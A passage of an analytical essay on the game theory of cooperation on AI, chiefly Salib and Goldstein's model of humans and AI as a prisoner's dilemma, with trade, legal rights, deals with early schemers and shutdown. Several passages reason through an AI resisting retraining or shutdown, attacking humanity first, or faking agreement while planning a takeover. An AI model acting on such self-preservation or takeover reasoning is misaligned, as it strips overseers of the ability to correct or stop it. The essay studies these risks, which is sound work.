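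Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a punishment that could still work after the race is over. Manheim writes in terms of defection and game-theoretic payoffs, and accepts that the advantage from defecting on any AI treaty would be tremendous. He adds a player that others have left out, the superintelligence itself. If people agree publicly and widely that anyone who breaks an agreement on AI should lose more than they gained by it, a future system would probably learn this from its training data. If the system were friendly, it might punish its makers for defecting or refuse to reward them, and a company thinking of defecting would have to take that into account.

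Manheim gives no figures, but the illustration shows why the punishment has to exceed the gain. If punishment were certain, a penalty of more than 47 points would deter a company tempted by the prize of 50. If the company thought the system had only a one-in-ten chance of punishing it, the penalty would have to exceed 470.

The proposal depends on the defector having built a system that cares about broken agreements, which a defector would have strong reason to avoid. Manheim answers that a system indifferent to earlier commitments would be untrustworthy for its makers too, so building one would defeat their purpose. That is a good argument for a cautious company, but it will do less to deter one that is confident it can control what it builds. Such a company is also more likely to defect. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at the margin. Companies and countries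 would still have to settle the rules it enforces, so the proposal supports an agreement between them once one exists but does not produce the first act of cooperation.

### The United States and China

Countries face the same difficulties, with fewer ways to check what the other side is doing. Amodei refuses to pause mainly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He supports both safety talks with China and continued export controls, and welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents.

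Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of how this debate usually goes. One speaker proposes that America and China both pause, and the other keeps objecting that China would race ahead while America stood still. That is an objection to cooperating unconditionally, which nobody in the dialogue has proposed. The supporter of a pause acknowledges serious problems, including that China might refuse, or might agree and then "secretly defect".

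Martin and Kelly argue that restraint is rational for both the United States and China. In a single round of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, restraint would be irrational because racing gives each country a better outcome whatever the other does. Restraint can be rational for both if racing is dangerous enough to the country that does it. In the game in the last row of the table, each government would pause even if it didn't care about the other's welfare or trust its promises. In the stag hunt, restraint is rational for each only if it expects restraint from the other. Convincing each government of the danger would be enough for restraint in the first of these two games, but in the stag hunt each would also need to know that the other was convinced.

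Even with ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs, restraint can be rational in a repeated game if each country can detect a breach and respond before it has lost too much. The size of the American lead therefore matters. A country well ahead could discover a rival's secret programme late and still recover, so it risks less by slowing down first.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants the United States to use its position in this way. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown at home would not be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement.

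This is a conditional pause at the scale of a country. If negotiations fail and China's government seems determined to race, Lifland would have America resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. That is a milder response than tit for tat's, and it limits the danger from America's own AI during the race. But the American government would have to decide when China had refused, which is the kind of judgement Irving thinks companies would find hard, and China has reasons to obscure the evidence.

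## Humans and advanced AI: who would attack first

AI systems can't sign agreements as companies and governments can, because the law treats them as their owners' property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that this inability could push humans and advanced AI into a war that leaves both worse off. They propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue.

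### One round, played for everything

The model has two players, humanity and an AI. The AI's goals partly conflict with human ones, it can plan around what humans will do, and it is strong enough that either side might win a war. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that would stop humans from pursuing their goals. The table lists the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

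| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The payoffs are the usual ones multiplied by a thousand, so attacking gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains resources the other side would have used, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that a war in which both sides attack is the most destructive. They accept that other assumptions would produce chicken or a stag hunt. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape.

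Present law gives both humans and AIs a reason to attack first. A company gains by replacing an AI that does what the company wants 70 percent of the time with one that does so 80 percent of the time. The replaced AI would achieve none of its own goals, so it has a reason to resist. If it resisted, the police and courts would side with the company, which gives the AI a reason to treat all of humanity as its opponent.

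Each side also has a reason to make its attack final, which would leave the loser no later round in which to retaliate, as in a race that ends when one company wins. An AI that killed only the executive who wanted to shut it down, for example, would soon face everyone else. The threat of legal penalties wouldn't deter the AI either, because it already expects to lose everything.

### Protecting an AI's welfare

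Some philosophers want to protect AI systems from the worst kinds of treatment, in case the systems can suffer. Salib and Goldstein ask whether such protection would also keep humans safe. The law might forbid a company from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent, but still let the company make it work almost all the time.

With the payoffs above, this could prevent a war. Suppose the protection transfers 1,500 points from humans to an AI that submits to them. The AI then earns 1,500 by obeying humans who exploit it and 1,000 by attacking them, so it obeys. Humans earn 3,500 by exploiting an obedient AI and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they exploit it. But this peace depends on the exploitation, because if humans left the AI alone, it would earn 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by not attacking.

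The arrangement also works only for some payoffs. The transfer must exceed 1,000 points, or the AI will attack, and it must leave humans with more than 3,000, or they will stop exploiting. Both conditions can be met only if attacking a peaceful opponent yields more than 4,000 points. At 3,999, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer meets both conditions.

Salib and Goldstein also object that every point the AI receives lowers the humans' payoff, so humans always have a reason to withdraw the protection later. An AI that expects them to do so faces the original game again and has the same incentive to attack.

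### Many small trades

A contract not to attack would be equally hard to believe, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But if either side broke a contract to exchange some computing time for a vaccine, the courts would still be there to enforce it.

Without enforcement, such an exchange is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the buyer gains by not paying and the seller gains by not delivering. Salib and Goldstein give it the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They suppose that the victim can sue, which leaves each side with 2 points after a breach. Keeping the contract earns each side 3, so both keep it.

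The other two rights let an AI benefit from its contracts. Without property rights, an owner could take whatever the AI had earned, and people could dictate the terms of a deal by threatening to destroy the AI if it had no right to sue over harm. Corporations already have all three rights.

In the combined game, each side decides in every round whether to trade or attack. If both trade, each earns 3 points and the game continues. Attacking a side that is trading earns the attacker 5,000 points and ends the game. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001 points, more than it would have earned by attacking in the first round.

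With continuation probability δ, lasting trade is worth 3/(1−δ), so it beats an attack when δ is at least 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and say that including it would generally just require more rounds, but that is true only above this threshold. At δ = 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000 points. If each round is a day, the chance that trade will end and the discount for waiting can together come to no more than about 20 percent a year. If each round is a week, the limit is about 3 percent. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show how patient the players may need to be when one attack is worth far more than one trade.

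A long future doesn't guarantee peace either. A side that trades while the other attacks gets 0 points instead of the 1,000 it would have got by attacking too, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein recognize that they have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The next table shows how confident each side has to be that the other will trade for trading to be the better choice.

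| Expected rounds of trade | Total value of trade | Trading is better if the chance that the other side will trade is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

At 1,667 rounds, peace is possible only if each side is almost certain that the other won't attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while humans could still take everything a weak AI produces. Humans would lose something by giving up that power, so granting the rights then would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

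### If one side can see the end coming

Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that peace in this model requires a game with no known last round. Daniel Filan pressed Salib on this point in a podcast interview, *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), recalling the Cold War argument that if America was going to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, it might as well do so today. Salib agreed that if both sides can foresee the date of a war, they will fight now, and said that people should be "medium worried" about it. But an end millions of years away might not matter, and people and countries mostly behave as if their dealings could go on indefinitely.

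The article's appendix seems to avoid the problem only because it leaves out the points an attacker has already earned. Its players trade in all three rounds of a game where each round of trade earns 4 points and a successful attack earns 10. After two rounds each side has 8 points, so a third trade brings it to 12. The appendix compares this with 10 points for attacking, as if that were the attacker's total for the whole game. If the attacker kept its 8 points, it would finish with 18 and would attack in the last round.

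The main model also assumes that war erases the gains from past trade. This is hard to defend, since a patient cured by a traded medicine stays cured after a war begins. Only the prospect of future trade can deter an attack, so even a thousand rounds of peaceful trade give no protection once one side expects trade to stop.

Filan also worried that trade could bring the end closer by making the AI stronger. An example from Salib and Goldstein helps to show why. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning will soon rise to 90 percent, it could then expect 72 percent from a war, which leaves humans at most 28 percent in any later bargain. If humans care only about the eventual division, they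 do better to fight now, when they can expect 40 percent. The AI could promise not to use its future strength, but nobody could enforce that promise. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that such commitment problems are especially likely between humans and AI, partly because an AI's abilities may increase suddenly.

Salib and Goldstein reply that the rights should come with duties. The law could forbid an AI to improve itself without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence, and could require it to report how it uses computing power. An AI that owns property has something to lose, so it can be punished with fines. They also suggest that humans prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips if they were about to lose a war with AI, because losing that production would hurt the AI more than it hurt people.

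None of this would restrain an AI that could win with few losses and had no use for people. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights make no difference in that case: "We are dead either way." For weaker systems that could still threaten humanity, they think rights reduce the danger on balance, because war is practically certain without rights and at worst would only be postponed with them. They concede that a postponed war could be worse if humans could have won the earlier one. Their conclusion also depends heavily on war being so likely without rights. If monitoring could keep an AI that had no rights harmless for decades, granting it rights might create the danger.

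### When the AI can do every job better

If humans had nothing to sell, trade would end and the incentive to attack would return. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans may have something to sell for much longer than people expect. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because her half hour is worth $500.

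An AI could be in the lawyer's position. Suppose its goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible and it is short of computer chips. Chip time spent on maintaining its servers can't be used to find primes, so it may prefer to pay people to do the maintenance, even if it could do the work better. If it is short of energy instead, the argument fails, because people need energy to live and the AI would gain by taking their share.

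Filan also objected that an AI might value human work at less than it costs to keep a person alive, and that explaining a job to someone much slower might be more trouble than doing it. Salib agreed that both could happen and wanted economists to find out when. The argument requires only that neither side can foresee when trade will stop being worthwhile, and Filan asked whether it would then be better not to investigate. Guive Assadi, who also wants AI systems to have property rights, told Filan (2026), in *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that Salib's scheme differs from his own because Salib expects AIs to still want human employees.

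### Promises that people could break

Filan asked why repeated trade needs contracts at all. With the payoffs of an unenforced exchange, tit for tat already deters cheating when δ is at least 2/3. Salib replied that reputation works best in small groups whose members keep meeting, and that large economies also rely on law. Trade with an AI also needs contracts because an owner who cheats the AI can retrain it or turn it off, so the AI may never get the next round.

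Legal rights help the AI only if it can expect human courts to rule in its favour. Someone who takes an AI's work and refuses to pay gets 5 points if the court does nothing and 2 if it enforces the contract, compared with 3 for paying. In a single deal, people therefore have a reason to pay only if the AI has at least a two-in-three chance of winning in court.

Since 2025, several researchers have looked for ways to make promises believable without waiting for new laws. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AI systems that are misaligned but too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Humans could pay them to help prevent takeovers by more dangerous successors. If an AI thinks humans have a one-in-ten chance of keeping their word, they must promise it ten times as much as they would if it fully trusted them.

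*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) discusses deals in which an AI agrees to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. Humans would pay it afterwards, once they had checked that it complied and would spend the money acceptably. Nardo favours a scheme, suggested by the law professor Gabriel Weil, in which the AI relies less on courts to rule for it in a novel case and more on particular people to keep their promises.

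The AI must also be able to tell that the offer is real. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that developers routinely lie to their models in safety tests and control much of what the models see, so an offer of payment might be another test. Following a proposal by Lukas Finnveden, Forethought drafted a policy that would state when a company intends to be honest with its models. This could help, but a model would still have to believe that the policy it was reading was genuine and that the company followed it.

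*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete soon, in a way the AI can verify. Such a deal requires much less trust, because the AI doesn't have to wait years for what it was promised. But a quick deal gives the AI less reason to behave well once it is complete. The peace Salib and Goldstein describe depends on a long series of such deals, so the AI would have to expect further deals after each one.

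### Unknown goals

Trade also requires that each side can give the other something it wants. If an AI valued human suffering, its gain would be a human loss, so no bargain could satisfy both. Salib suggested testing AIs for such values before release.

Observing how an AI trades would reveal little about what it plans to do later. An AI that intended to attack once it was strong enough would keep its contracts until then, just as a rational player in a hundred-round match can imitate tit for tat until the last few rounds.

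Salib explained that uncertainty about strength also leads to war when the two sides' estimates differ, though they may stay at peace if they are equally unsure. In the earlier example, if each side believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 percent of all resources from a war, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely, because an AI's abilities are hard to measure and its reasoning is hard to interpret. Filan proposed carefully testing what AI systems can do, and Salib agreed. For the same reason, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a general right to privacy.

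### Could humans still turn it off?

If testing missed a dangerous goal, people would want to shut the AI down. According to the essay *Thanks to Rights-Balancing*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian that giving AIs rights would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down". Salib's scheme does include a right not to be turned off at will, but he would keep shutdown as the most severe punishment. Salib and Goldstein also expect people to override the rights of any AI that attempted a takeover.

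*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers the objection with human rights law, which regularly limits one person's rights to protect another's. A legal process could do the same between a person and an AI. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that a dangerous model might be more likely to accept a recall if it trusted people to respect its rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) predicts that an AI without rights would fake agreement with human values and quietly plan a takeover. These arguments are plausible for an AI that would survive the recall with most of its goals intact. If the recall would end in deletion or retraining, a fair hearing gives the AI much less reason to comply.

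The rights would also take away much of what makes an AI valuable to its developer, since the company could no longer direct all of the AI's work. Filan suspected that companies would then stop building such systems, which would make the proposal in effect a pause on AI. Salib suggested that an AI could owe its developer perhaps 15 or 20 percent of its revenue until investors had earned a hundred times their money. The AI might accept this in return for having been built. But each payment would reduce the AI's gains from trade, and Salib acknowledged that if peace was only slightly better for the AI than war, even a small tax could make war the better option.
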